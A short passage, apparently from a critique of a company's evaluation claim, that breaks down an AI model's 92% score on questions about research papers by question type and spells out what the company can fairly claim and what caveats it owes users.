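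The 92% is sound as an average, but it is raised by stated-fact questions, which make up 60% of the test. On the 30 implication questions the model got 73%, and with so few questions the true figure could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. The model answered one question in five wrong at least once in eight tries. The company could fairly say that its model, given the full paper, finds stated facts about as well as any reader could and did roughly as well overall as a doctoral student with 45 minutes. It should add that users need to check any answer about what the results imply.
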